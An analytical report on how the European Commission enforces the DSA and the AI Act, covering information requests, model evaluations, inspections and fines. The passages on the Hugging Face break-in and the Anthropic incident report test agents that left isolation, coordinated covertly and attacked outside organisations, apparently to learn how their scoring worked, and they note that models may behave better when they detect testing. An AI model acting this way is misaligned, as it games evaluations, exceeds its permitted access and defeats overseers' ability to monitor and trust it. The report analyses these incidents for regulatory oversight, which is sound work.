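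Microsoft's answers about Bing did not satisfy the Commission. On 17 May, the Commission issued a decision requiring Microsoft to provide the missing material by 27 May. It asked for internal documents and data on the chatbot Copilot in Bing and the image generator Image Creator by Designer, and said it suspected that Bing might have breached the DSA. Microsoft said publicly that it had been cooperating fully.

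The Commission had opened no formal proceedings against Bing by the end of 2025, and it never published an explanation. The documents may have resolved its concerns, or it may have had more urgent cases. Outsiders can't tell which, so they can't easily judge whether the request changed anything in the product.

In these letters, the platform enforcers used binding powers to ask about chatbots and deepfakes more than two years before the AI Office could do so. The DSA let them ask only because the AI features were part of a very large service.

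### The letters of August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler gives this date, which fits Virkkunen's statement in a Euractiv interview published on 26 August that the Commission had used the new powers that week. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that a Commission spokesman confirmed the requests on 26 August, earlier than the 1 September date given in a Spanish blog post, *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026).

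The letters went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. One of their two subjects was copyright and transparency. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had written to developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not replied to informal questions about copyright. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, had just searched for these summaries and counted about 20 models without one (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026).

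The other subject was safety and security. The Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models how they stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Mätzler confirms that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions on Article 55.

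Euractiv gives the figure of 30 for the copyright questions alone, while Borak gives it for the whole round, so it is unclear how many companies had to answer the security questions. The Commission did not publish the recipients' names.

### Did the AI Office copy the idea of asking many companies at once?

In January 2024, DG CONNECT's platform enforcers asked 17 services how they gave researchers access to public data. These were all the services in the first group of designations except Wikipedia and X. X was already under investigation on the same point. Two months later, the enforcers sent requests about generative AI to eight services.

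But competition officials did this earlier and on a far larger scale. Between 2015 and 2017, the Commission gathered evidence from nearly 1,900 companies for an inquiry into online commerce. So the August letters fit DSA practice, but they don't show that the AI Office learned the method from the platform directorates.

The AI Office also had its own reason to write to many companies. The platform enforcers work from a list of designated services, but nobody designates ordinary general-purpose models, and a provider may not think that its model is one. According to Mätzler, the requests showed that the Office expects companies to have checked whether they meet the criteria, prepared their documentation and appointed a representative. Writing to many companies takes little effort and shows the Office which of them have done so.

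Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had not written to every provider because it had been in close dialogue with some of them for months. Lawfare had suggested in May that the Office might question all signatories of the Code of Practice to establish a routine. The Office instead focused its copyright questions on companies that had left gaps. This is closer to the Commission's guidelines, under which non-signatories can expect more requests than signatories.

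### Burden and secrecy

AI companies have said little in public about the letters. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately respond when Euractiv asked whether they had received one. Companies have fought over information requests under competition law for decades, and those disputes are the best guide to the objections AI companies could raise.

Meta made the most relevant complaint in 2020, when the Commission ordered it to hand over internal documents containing certain search terms. Meta argued that the terms would mostly produce irrelevant material, including employees' medical and financial details. The Commission answered that it needed the documents for its investigation, and later agreed to examine the most sensitive ones in a virtual data room before adding any to its file. The EU's General Court ruled for the Commission in 2023, and Meta appealed.

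Companies have sometimes successfully challenged the Commission's requests for information. In *HeidelbergCement* (2016), the Court of Justice annulled a decision that required a cement producer to answer a very long questionnaire, because the Commission had explained its purpose too vaguely. In *Orkem* (1989), the Court held that the Commission can demand facts and existing documents but can't force a company to admit a breach. The same principles would probably apply under the AI Act, which also requires the Commission to state the purpose of a request. However, a provider would have a weaker case for calling a request too burdensome where it covers technical documentation that the Act already obliges the provider to keep.

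Confidentiality is the more serious worry for an AI company, because a full answer to the August security questions would describe how it guards its model weights, and that description could help someone steal them. Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission to protect trade secrets, to request only data it strictly needs and to secure what it receives. Individual members of the Scientific Panel who want data must first declare how they will use and protect it, according to Springlex, and the AI Office can refuse if it foresees a risk to security or confidentiality.

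The AI Office could also put one model provider's answers in the file of a case against a competitor. The European Commission's procedural regulation for the AI Act allows the accused company to see the documents cited in the preliminary findings, with business secrets removed. That company's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the whole file without redactions, but they may not share the contents with their client. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document even from them.

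These rules are almost word for word the same as those in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/1201* (2023), the procedural regulation for the DSA. They differ in how they protect business secrets, which affects the August letters. The DSA regulation protects business secrets in any information the Commission collects, while the corresponding article for AI models covers only information obtained for proceedings the Commission has opened. Until the Commission opens a case, a model provider has to rely on Article 78 of the AI Act.

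### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission has mainly followed up on two incidents from the summer, the break-in at Hugging Face and a similar one in which Anthropic's Claude gained access to three outside organisations during tests. Both companies told the Commission about the incidents before they became public, according to a news report carried by Euronext. Officials said at the time that they might follow up more formally.

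The requests came after the companies had voluntarily handed over documents that the AI Office judged insufficient. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, attributes this to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). In October Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests. She added that several Chinese companies had too, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic may not have been among the August recipients, because Virkkunen said then that the Commission was not sending requests to some companies it was already talking to.

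The later questions were much more specific than those of August. According to a report summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and security in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The European Commission notes that the Scientific Panel had discussed the same problem at a special meeting on 9 October, although nothing indicates that the Panel formally asked the Commission to make the request.

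OpenAI and Anthropic have both replied. A Commission spokesperson said on the record that officials were still assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Unnamed sources told Bloomberg that formal proceedings could open in December or January.

The companies may have a legal objection to these questions besides burden and secrecy. The AI Act exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, and both incidents happened during tests. If the exemption covers those tests, a company could argue that the Commission doesn't need the information to assess compliance. The Commission could reasonably reply that Article 55 requires providers to assess risks from a model's development as well as its use. It also can't decide whether the exemption applies until it knows which models were involved and what they did.

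Even when companies answer fully, the AI Office has to rely on what they tell it. Uuk describes an open letter to EU leaders in which the think tanks Pour Demain and The Future Society, with other signatories, raised this problem. They want the EU to be able to check providers' claims independently, such as those about computing power used or safety test results.

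## Access to algorithms, models and premises

Under both laws, the Commission can check some of a company's answers for itself. Officials investigating a platform can search its offices, query its databases and order it to keep documents. Officials investigating a model can test it and ask for its source code and weights, but they can't search the developer's offices for evidence of what its staff knew.

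### Inspecting a platform

In the Council of the European Union's text, Article 69 of the DSA allows Commission officials to enter any premises, land or vehicle of a very large service. They can copy records, seal rooms and require explanations of the company's IT systems, algorithms and data handling. They can also inspect other businesses that may know about a suspected breach, such as the service's auditor.

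A company must submit to an inspection that the Commission orders by decision, or risk a fine and daily penalties. If it resists, the member state must help the officials, with police if necessary. Some countries require a judge's permission for this help. The judge may check that the decision is authentic and that the planned use of force is neither arbitrary nor excessive, but can't question whether the inspection is necessary. Only the EU's Court of Justice can review that.

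Officials can also question employees during inspections. At other times, the Commission can interview only people who consent. Under the European Commission's procedural regulation for the DSA, officials may record the answers and must give the company a copy. If an employee had no authority to speak for the company, the company can send a correction, but the original answer stays in the file.

### Access orders and retention orders

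Article 72 lets the Commission order a platform to give access to its databases and algorithms and explain how they work. This is a monitoring power, so the Commission doesn't need to suspect a breach first. The procedural regulation defines a database broadly, as any relevant data the company has, even if spread over several systems. The Commission can run its own searches, and it can ask for data in real time, in bulk or through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program request data from another.

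The Commission can also issue a retention order, which requires a platform to keep documents. Platforms change their algorithms constantly, and without one, old settings and internal messages may be gone by the time officials know which ones matter. The Commission sets the period and the range of documents, and can extend the period later.

### When the AI Office may evaluate a model

The equivalent power for AI models has narrower conditions. The European Commission's *Article 92*, from its consolidated text of the AI Act, gives two grounds for an evaluation:

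- The AI Office wants to assess whether a provider complies with the Act, and the information it gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. This ground covers every general-purpose model.
- The AI Office wants to investigate systemic risks at EU level, in particular after a formal alert from the Scientific Panel. This ground covers only models with systemic risk.

In both cases the Office must first consult the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives. The Office may also hold a structured dialogue with the provider about the provider's own tests and safeguards.

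Lawfare describes information requests, evaluations and corrective measures as powers that escalate in sequence. That fits the first ground for an evaluation, but the second doesn't require an information request. The difference could matter for OpenAI and Anthropic. Euronews reported that the Office had found their documents insufficient, but the companies had disclosed those documents voluntarily, so the documents don't satisfy the first ground by themselves. The companies' later replies to formal requests could satisfy it if the Office finds those insufficient too.

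### How deep the access can go

The Commission requests access to a model by decision. Article 2 of the European Commission's procedural regulation for the AI Act says what this access may include:

- APIs, through which testers send the model inputs and receive its outputs;
- the source code;
- the model's weights;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the means to inspect and change the state of the system while the testers interact with the model;
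- internal access, which may match or exceed what the provider gives its own employees.

The Commission can't demand all of this in every case, because the access has to suit the purpose of the evaluation. A check on a provider's copyright policy would hardly justify a request for the model's weights, but a check on how well the provider protects those weights from theft might.

Under the AI Act regulation, the decision must specify the technical means, the components, the conditions and the deadline. It can also set minimum speeds, so that a provider cannot offer a connection too slow for serious testing. The DSA regulation only says that the Commission "may" specify the technical means. The recitals of the AI Act regulation give legal certainty and proportionality as the reasons for the stricter duty.

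The Commission proposed much of this list in its March 2026 draft. CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) noted that the draft included source code, weights and hosting infrastructure. These items remained after a four-week public consultation.

Article 2 also lets the Commission require a provider to switch off any logging that would record the Commission's access, as far as necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. The DSA regulation has no such rule. A provider that could read the evaluators' questions might train its model to pass the tests, and the Office would then have to design new ones. But logs also help a provider notice theft or misuse. Disputes about what the model did may also be harder to settle without them, so the Office will need good records of its own.

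### Can the AI Office enter a model provider's offices?

No article on the supervision of model providers, including Article 92, lets the Commission enter premises. Access to hosting infrastructure might involve a visit to a data centre, but only if the provider cooperates. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it but can't call on the police.

The AI Act does not expressly empower the AI Office to order model providers to keep documents. Article 89 lets the Office take "the necessary actions to monitor" providers' compliance. Article 72 of the DSA begins with almost the same wording but also includes access and retention orders, which Article 89 does not. The Office could argue that "necessary actions" include retention orders, since the DSA treats them as an example of such actions. A provider would answer that lawmakers knew the DSA's wording and left that part out.

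The provider's case became stronger in July 2026, when lawmakers wrote both missing powers into the Digital Omnibus, but only for AI systems. The text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, adds Article 75a to the AI Act. The article covers only AI systems that the AI Office supervises itself, such as ChatGPT. The Office can inspect the providers' EU premises, question their staff, order access to the systems and make the providers retain data. It has had these powers since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*.

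| | DSA: very large services | AI Act: models | AI Act: systems under the AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter premises | Yes | No | Yes, in the EU |
| Order access | Databases and algorithms | The model, including code and weights | The AI system |
| Order the company to keep documents | Yes | No express power | Yes |
| Maximum fine for refusing | 1% of income or turnover | 3% of turnover or €15 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
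| Daily penalty for refusing an inspection | Yes | Not applicable | Yes |

Lawmakers clearly adapted parts of Article 75a from the DSA. The article's retention order covers documents "deemed to be necessary to assess the implementation of and compliance with the obligations", the same words as in Article 72 of the DSA, with "data" added. The inspection power is harder to trace because the DSA's version comes from competition law. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* compared the inspection powers in the Council's draft to those in competition law.

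It is unclear whether the AI Office could use an inspection of a system to learn about a model. For example, OpenAI makes both ChatGPT and the models behind it, so officials could visit its Dublin office to check whether ChatGPT follows the AI Act's transparency rules. They might find documents about how OpenAI assesses the risks of its models. Article 75a limits the use of what they find to the purposes of the Act, which also covers models, but officials must tell the company the subject and purpose of the investigation during the inspection.

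In *Dow Benelux* (1989), a competition case, the Court of Justice held that the Commission can't use documents from an inspection for a purpose other than the stated one, but may open a new inquiry into something it found by chance. If the same rule applies here, the Office could send OpenAI an information request about those documents, but it shouldn't use the visit as a pretext.

A visit by the platform directorates would help even less because, according to the Omnibus's recitals, enforcers can use information obtained under the DSA to enforce the AI Act, and vice versa, only if the company agrees.

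The lack of inspections matters more when a provider works in Europe. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do much of their research in the United States, where Commission officials can't force their way into an office. For these companies, remote access to a model is probably more useful than a search in Dublin. An inspection power over models would make a bigger difference for Mistral AI, which has its headquarters in Paris. A search in Europe can still reach data stored abroad. In 2024 the President of the EU's General Court refused to suspend an inspection of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, in which the Commission had asked the company's European subsidiaries for emails stored in China.

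### Who can test a model for the Commission

Both laws let the Commission appoint outside experts. For platforms, these experts add to the work of ECAT and the Commission's contractors. For models, the Commission can choose members of the Scientific Panel directly, pick experts from a list it compiles after a public call, or buy evaluations through ordinary procurement.

To assess an expert's independence, both procedural regulations require the Commission to consider whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a company. The wording is almost the same, so the AI Act regulation very probably derives from the DSA one. The rules on past contracts differ. Under the DSA regulation, the Commission looks back 24 months, but only at contracts with the provider concerned. Under the AI Act regulation, it looks back at least 12 months, at contracts with that provider "or any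 other provider", and must also consider earlier evaluations that the expert carried out for the Commission.

Suppose a testing group worked for company A 18 months ago and for company B six months ago, and the Commission now wants it to examine A. Under the DSA rule, the Commission would consider only the work for A. Under the AI Act rule, it would have to consider the work for B and could also consider the work for A, because "at least" allows it to look back further. Neither rule automatically excludes anyone, because the Commission only has to take such contracts into account.

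The wider scope comes from the AI Act, which requires these experts to be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. The Commission chose the shorter period, and the recitals give no reason for it. One plausible reason is the small number of qualified evaluators. Most evaluators of advanced models gained their experience by working with the few companies that make them, so combining the wider scope with a 24-month period might have disqualified almost every experienced group. Under the 12-month period, a group becomes eligible again after a year without industry work, but a small organisation may struggle to go even that long without the income.

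A provider can object to an expert in writing, with reasons. The Commission may end the appointment if the expert's independence comes into serious doubt or the expert fails to protect confidential information.

The AI Office is also trying to set standards for the evaluators that companies hire under Article 55. It plans to score them on qualifications and independence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, a report on a July 2026 workshop with experts from 19 organisations. The scores wouldn't apply to experts whom the Commission appoints under Article 92, but many of the same candidates would probably be considered for both roles.

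The Office has planned a second workshop, on "embedded evaluations", for January 2027. The European Commission's *Call for participants* describes these as assessments in which outsiders get employee-like access to a provider's internal models, staff and documents over an extended period. Such evaluators could learn some of what an inspection would uncover, including how staff dealt with warnings. However, Article 92 doesn't let the Office place evaluators among a company's staff, so it would need the company's consent.

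### What the Commission has used so far

The platform enforcers have used retention orders in several prominent cases. In December 2024, after Romania's annulled presidential election, the Commission ordered TikTok to preserve data on the risks its service might pose to national elections held in the EU between 24 November 2024 and 31 March 2025. The Commission opened formal proceedings less than two weeks later.

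In January 2025 the Commission used Article 72 more fully against X, which was already under investigation. It ordered X to keep internal documents about future changes to its recommender algorithms until the end of the year, and asked for documents about recent changes. It also requested access to some of X's commercial APIs so that officials could directly examine content moderation and how posts spread. A year later the Commission extended the retention order to the end of 2026 and widened it to include documents about Grok.

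The Commission has not announced a search of a company's offices under the DSA. It searched Temu's Dublin office in late 2025, but it was looking for evidence of foreign subsidies under a different law. It may have carried out a DSA search without announcing it, since it publishes few documents from its DSA investigations.

No evaluation under Article 92 had become public by early December 2026. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier warned companies on 11 September that the Commission could evaluate models and, in extreme cases, restrict or recall them. He did not announce an evaluation.

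### What the Hugging Face break-in would require

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is a good case for comparing the two kinds of investigation. In August, METR, an independent group that tests advanced models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. They seemed to do so mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the test they were taking.

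A platform investigator would know how to handle much of this. Logs, internal messages and interviews can show when the agents left their test environment, who at OpenAI noticed, and how long the company took to stop them. They can also show whether OpenAI's security matched what it had told the AI Office, and whether it reported the incident on time. This evidence could be enough to prove a breach of the cybersecurity or incident-reporting duties without testing the model.

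The same records are a poor guide to what the model would do next time. To find out whether X's algorithm promoted certain accounts, officials can check a very large number of recommendations that X has already made. The AI Office also needs to know whether OpenAI's agents would attack another company if they had a different task or stronger safeguards, but the logs only cover what the agents have already done. Even the agents' reasons for acting are uncertain, because a model's written reasoning isn't always a reliable account of why it acts.

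An evaluation could answer more of these questions. Testers could put the model in similar but secure conditions, vary the task and the safeguards, and count how often it tries to break out. API access might not be enough, since the agents worked together with tools and software that OpenAI had set up around the model. Testers would probably also need internal access to that setup.

Evaluation results would still be limited, because a model may behave better when it detects that it is being tested, and a hundred harmless runs don't prove that the next will be harmless. An evaluation also can't show whether a manager ignored a warning, so the AI Office would need internal documents as well. It is less able than the platform directorates to get them, because it has no inspection power and it is unclear whether it can order OpenAI to retain its logs. Until a court settles that question, its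 safest course is to request the logs early under Article 91.

The Office might not be able to evaluate the model involved. Constantin reported that lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers the incidents. The Act's exclusion of research models might apply. According to Cornelißen, the Commission declined to say which versions were available in the EU. If the agents ran on an unreleased model, the Office might have to test a related model already on the market, without knowing how far the results apply to the model used in the attack on Hugging Face.

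## From preliminary findings to a fine

Under both laws, the Commission has to tell a company what it is accused of, show it the evidence and consider its reply before imposing a fine. The DSA sets out most of this procedure in its own articles. The AI Act leaves much of it to the Commission's procedural regulation, which came into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). That was eight days after the AI Office's enforcement powers began.

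### Opening a case

The Commission opened its first DSA case, against X, on 18 December 2023. It suspected X of doing too little about illegal content and disinformation, misleading users with its blue checkmarks, keeping a poor public archive of its advertisements, and obstructing researchers who wanted public data.

Opening a case doesn't establish a breach, and the DSA sets no deadline for finishing the case. The Commission can order interim measures or accept commitments only after it opens proceedings. A case can end in a decision that the company broke the law, with or without a fine. If the Commission finds no breach, it closes the case by decision.

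Under the European Commission's AI Act regulation, the Commission can end proceedings against a model provider only by imposing a fine or closing the case. Separately, Article 93 of the Act lets it request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It doesn't have to open proceedings before making such a request, so a provider could face a recall without facing a fine.

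Companies that build products on a model can complain to the AI Office about the model's provider. If such a complaint led to the case, the Commission must hear the complainant before closing it. Complaints about platforms go to the national coordinators, who can pass them on.

### Preliminary findings and the company's reply

The Commission sent X its preliminary findings on 12 July 2024, almost seven months after opening proceedings. They covered the checkmarks, the advertising archive and researchers' access, while the investigation into illegal content and disinformation continued. The Commission often divides cases this way, so one case can produce several sets of findings years apart.

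The European Commission's press release *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (3 December 2026) shows what preliminary findings contain. The Commission accuses Meta of failing to assess and reduce the risk of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Its evidence includes Meta's answers to information requests, complaints passed on by the Irish, Czech and Austrian coordinators, and Meta's own risk assessments, in which the risk stayed much the same for four years. The Commission suggests remedies, such as checking who advertisers are, and Meta can now read the file and reply. A model provider's reports to the AI Office could likewise become evidence against the provider.

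A company has at least 14 days to reply under the DSA and at least 21 under the AI Act regulation, compared with a minimum of four weeks in competition cases. Both procedural regulations limit the reply to 50 pages, excluding annexes that only supply evidence. That is roughly 40,000 words at the maximum of 4,700 characters a page. Under the DSA, a platform with an unusually complex case can ask for more pages. The AI Act regulation has no such exception, although a dispute about a model's capabilities could easily be more technical than one about an advertising archive.

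Companies accused under either law have no right to an oral hearing, which they would have in a competition case. They can see the Commission's file once they receive the preliminary findings, under the confidentiality rules that apply to information requests. The AI Act regulation also excludes the internal papers of the Scientific Panel and the AI Board from the file. If an alert from the Panel started the case, the provider may never see how the Panel reached its view, though the Commission can disclose whatever it needs to prove a breach.

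### The fine on X and its aftermath

On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million in the first decision finding a breach of the DSA (Pingen, 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). The Commission concluded that X exposed people to scams and impersonation by letting anyone pay for a blue checkmark, which users might take as proof of identity. It also found that X's advertising archive was unreliable and that its obstacles to researchers were unlawful.

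A company that has been fined still has to fix the problem. X had 60 working days to propose a solution for the checkmarks and 90 for the other two breaches, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. Article 75 of the DSA requires an action plan for breaches of the duties that bind only very large services. The European Board for Digital Services has a month to comment on the plan, and the Commission then has another month to decide whether it is good enough. If the company doesn't carry out the plan, the Commission can impose daily penalties.

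The Commission accepted X's plan on 15 July 2026. X has six months to carry it out, according to Novinky.cz's *Brusel přitvrzuje vůči síti X*. If X meets that deadline, it will correct the breaches about three years after the case opened. As of 6 November 2026, the Commission's list of enforcement steps showed no preliminary findings on illegal content or disinformation. By then, the Commission had widened its investigation of X to cover Grok.

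X has asked the EU's General Court to annul the fine. On 24 September 2026 the US Justice Department said it had applied to support X in court (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). EU member states may join such a case automatically, but anyone else must show an interest in the result. The General Court refused a similar American application in Apple's tax case in 2017, and the Court of Justice upheld the refusal.

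A lawsuit doesn't automatically suspend a Commission decision, which is why X had to produce an action plan while contesting the decision. The judges can annul the finding of a breach and can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Article 101 of the AI Act gives them the same power over fines on model providers. The General Court took about a year and a half to decide the challenges by Meta and TikTok to their supervisory fees, and the losing side can appeal on points of law.

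### Emergency orders

Under Article 70 of the DSA, the Commission can order interim measures before a case ends if there is an apparent breach and an urgent risk of serious damage to users. The case must already be open. The Commission came closest to doing this in the TikTok Lite case, when it announced that it intended to suspend the rewards programme, but TikTok suspended the programme first. The Commission's list includes no interim order against any platform.

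Article 5(3) of the Commission's procedural regulation for AI models lets it impose interim measures before it opens proceedings, if there is an apparent breach and an urgent risk to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act protects. The Commission can even keep a model off the market. Neither the DSA nor its procedural regulation contains anything comparable.

This power may not survive a challenge in court, because no article of the AI Act provides for it. The Act lets the Commission adopt "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for proceedings, and a provider could argue that an order to stop selling a product is far more than an arrangement. The order could also be difficult to enforce, because Article 101 allows a fine for ignoring a measure requested under Article 93 but doesn't mention interim orders.

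In *Camera Care* (1980), the Court of Justice held that the Commission could order interim measures in competition cases, although the regulation then in force had no article on them. The judges reasoned that the power to end a breach would be ineffective if the damage was done before the final decision. The Commission could make the same argument about its power to restrict or recall a model, but its position would be safer if it also based an urgent order on Article 93 of the Act. Article 94 applies a rule from product safety law that gives a company at least 10 working days to respond before an authority acts, except in urgent cases.

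### Settling with commitments

A platform can end all or part of a case by offering commitments. If the Commission is satisfied with them, it makes them binding by decision. The platform avoids a finding that it broke the law, and the Commission gets changes without proving a breach. If the platform breaks its commitments, the Commission can fine it up to 6% of turnover and reopen the case.

In one of two decisions on 5 December 2025, the Commission fined X partly for its advertising archive. In the other, TikTok, which the Commission had also accused of keeping an inadequate archive, avoided a fine by agreeing to improve it. Loyens & Loeff's *The Commission takes the lead*, a law firm's overview of DSA cases, notes that TikTok promised to show advertisements in full as users see them and to add search options and filters.

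The Commission can accept a company's commitments on some issues and still fine it over others. In June 2025 it accepted a package of commitments from AliExpress and, on the same day, issued preliminary findings that the marketplace did too little about illegal products. Thirteen months later it fined AliExpress €550 million over its handling of illegal products up to at least June 2025 (Corder, 2026, *EU hits AliExpress with a record 550 million-euro fine*). AliExpress called the fine disproportionate.

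The AI Act's provision on commitments is narrower. Article 93(3) lets the Commission make commitments binding if the provider of a model with systemic risk offers them during a structured dialogue and they address a systemic risk at EU level. The dialogue can take place before any proceedings. The article doesn't cover a dispute over a missing copyright policy or training summary, so the Commission would have to settle such a dispute informally or continue with the case.

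It is also less clear what happens when a model provider breaks its commitments. The procedural regulation lets the Commission reopen a closed case. But Article 101 allows fines for ignoring measures the Commission has "requested", and commitments are offered by the company. The Commission would probably argue that binding commitments count as requested measures. Otherwise it would have to prove the original breach.

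### What DSA cases have produced

The dates below come mainly from the Commission's list. Preliminary findings on different subjects have separate rows.

| Company and subject | Opened | Preliminary findings | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X: checkmarks, advertising archive, researchers' access | 18 December 2023 | 12 July 2024 | €120 million fine, 5 December 2025 |
| TikTok: advertising archive | 19 February 2024 | 15 May 2025 | Binding commitments, 5 December 2025 |
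| TikTok: addictive design | 19 February 2024 | 6 February 2026 | Pending |
| AliExpress: illegal products | 14 March 2024 | 18 June 2025 | €550 million fine, 20 July 2026 |
| AliExpress: other suspected breaches | 14 March 2024 | None | Binding commitments, 18 June 2025 |
| TikTok Lite: rewards programme | 22 April 2024 | None | Binding commitments, 5 August 2024 |
| Meta: reporting illegal content, complaints | 30 April 2024 | 24 October 2025 | Binding commitments, 30 November 2026 |
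| Meta: scam advertisements | 30 April 2024 | 3 December 2026 | Pending |
| Meta: children under 13 | 16 May 2024 | 29 April 2026 | Pending |
| Temu: risk assessment | 31 October 2024 | 28 July 2025 | €200 million fine, 28 May 2026 |
| Temu: measures against illegal products | 31 October 2024 | 17 November 2026 | Pending |
| Four pornography platforms: access by minors | 27 May 2025 | 26 March 2026 | Pending |

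The table omits some findings against TikTok and Meta, as well as the cases against Shein, Snapchat and Booking.com. The Commission opened those cases in 2026 and had issued no findings in them by early November.

Temu's case is probably the most useful guide for a dispute about a model provider's risk assessment. The Commission objected that Temu had relied on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about its own marketplace, and had underestimated how often customers would come across illegal goods. According to Loyens & Loeff, the Commission supported this with a test purchase in which many chargers failed basic safety checks. The AI Office could make a similar case against a provider that judged a model safe by citing general research, if the AI Office's own tests showed otherwise.

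Temu paid the fine, and the Commission accepted its action plan on 26 October 2026. Three weeks later, the Commission accused Temu of weak product checks, poor content moderation and ineffective penalties for sellers in *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act*. The new findings are about what Temu did to reduce its risks, whereas the first decision was about how it had assessed them.

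Meta's commitments took much longer to agree than TikTok's. The European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA* gives Meta four months to make it easier for users to report illegal content and contest moderation decisions. The Commission had opened the case 31 months earlier.

### How high the fines can go

The maximum fine for breaking the DSA's substantive rules is 6% of worldwide annual turnover. Under the AI Act, the maximum for model providers is 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could pay up to €600 million for a DSA breach and €300 million for a breach of its model duties. For companies with a turnover below €250 million, the AI Act's maximum is higher, because 6% of their turnover is less than €15 million.

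The AI Act's ceiling on fines for model providers, in Article 101, matches the Article 99 ceiling for most breaches by companies that supply or use high-risk AI systems. It doesn't come from the DSA. Article 99 limits fines on small companies to the lower of its two maximum amounts, but Article 101 has no such relief for small model providers. Competition law and the Digital Markets Act both allow fines of up to 10%, and the Digital Markets Act allows up to 20% for repeated breaches.

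The DSA fines on the two marketplaces were far below the ceiling. Each was roughly 0.4% of the parent company's annual turnover, which is well over €100 billion for Alibaba, the owner of AliExpress, and about €50 billion for PDD Holdings, the parent of Temu. At the same rate, an AI company with a turnover of €20 billion would be fined about €80 million. An order to withdraw a model could cost a rich developer much more than that.

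### The procedural regulations compared

The Commission has written three similar regulations on digital cases. It adopted the first, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/814*, for the Digital Markets Act (DMA) on 14 April 2023. The one for the DSA followed on 21 June 2023, and the one for the AI Act on 20 July 2026.

| Subject | DMA, 2023/814 | DSA, 2023/1201 | AI Act, 2026/1755 |
|---|---|---|---|
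| Opening a case | Article 5; the Commission must publish the opening | Not covered; Article 66 of the DSA applies | Article 5; no duty to publish |
| Interim measures before opening | None | None | Article 5(3) |
| Closing and reopening a case | Not covered | Not covered; the DSA has its own rules | Article 6 |
| Written reply | Article 6 | Article 4 | Article 7; at least 21 days |
| Length of reply | 50 pages, or as long as the findings if they are longer | 50 pages | 50 pages |
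| Permission for a longer reply | Possible | Possible | Not mentioned |
| Access to the file | Article 8 | Article 5 | Article 8 |
| Setting and extending deadlines | Articles 9 and 10 | Not covered | Articles 12 and 13 |
| Limitation periods | In the DMA itself | In the DSA itself | Articles 10 and 11 |

Much of what looks new in the Commission's procedural regulation for the AI Act fills gaps in the Act itself. The DSA already has rules on closing a case, reopening one after broken commitments, and limitation periods, but the AI Act has none of these for cases about AI models, so the Commission put them in the procedural regulation. It also added a ground for reopening that suits AI, a significant change in the systemic risks the model poses.

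The limitation rules closely follow Articles 77 and 78 of the DSA. The Commission has five years to fine a provider, counted from the day a continuing breach ends, and then five years to collect the money. Each investigative step restarts the first period, up to a total of ten years. If a provider stops breaking the rules on 1 March 2027, the Commission has until 1 March 2032 to fine it. An information request sent on 1 March 2030 would move that deadline to 1 March 2035, but further requests couldn't move it past 1 March 2037. Proceedings before the EU courts over a Commission decision extend the deadline by however long they last.

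The DSA lists inspections among the steps that restart the limitation period for fines. The AI Act regulation instead lists requests for access to a model and invitations to a structured dialogue. Such an invitation therefore gives the Commission more time to impose a fine, though it may seem friendly to the provider.

The limitation articles refer five times to periodic penalty payments, although the Commission can't impose these on model providers. A procedural regulation can't create a penalty that the Act itself doesn't provide for. The drafters appear to have copied the phrase along with the rest of the limitation rules.

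### DSA text or a common template

Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Enforcement of AI models' rules in preparation by EU Commission* that the Commission was "drawing on precedents" for the AI Act regulation. Some of these precedents can be identified from the wording.

The AI Act regulation's article on access to the file almost certainly comes from the DSA regulation. All three regulations have nearly the same text, but the DMA version has nine paragraphs, while the DSA and AI Act versions have the same eleven in the same order. The latter two also share a smaller change in wording. The DMA regulation forbids a company's outside lawyers to show documents to anyone not "bound by" the terms of disclosure, and in the other two, this became anyone who is not "a signatory to" them.

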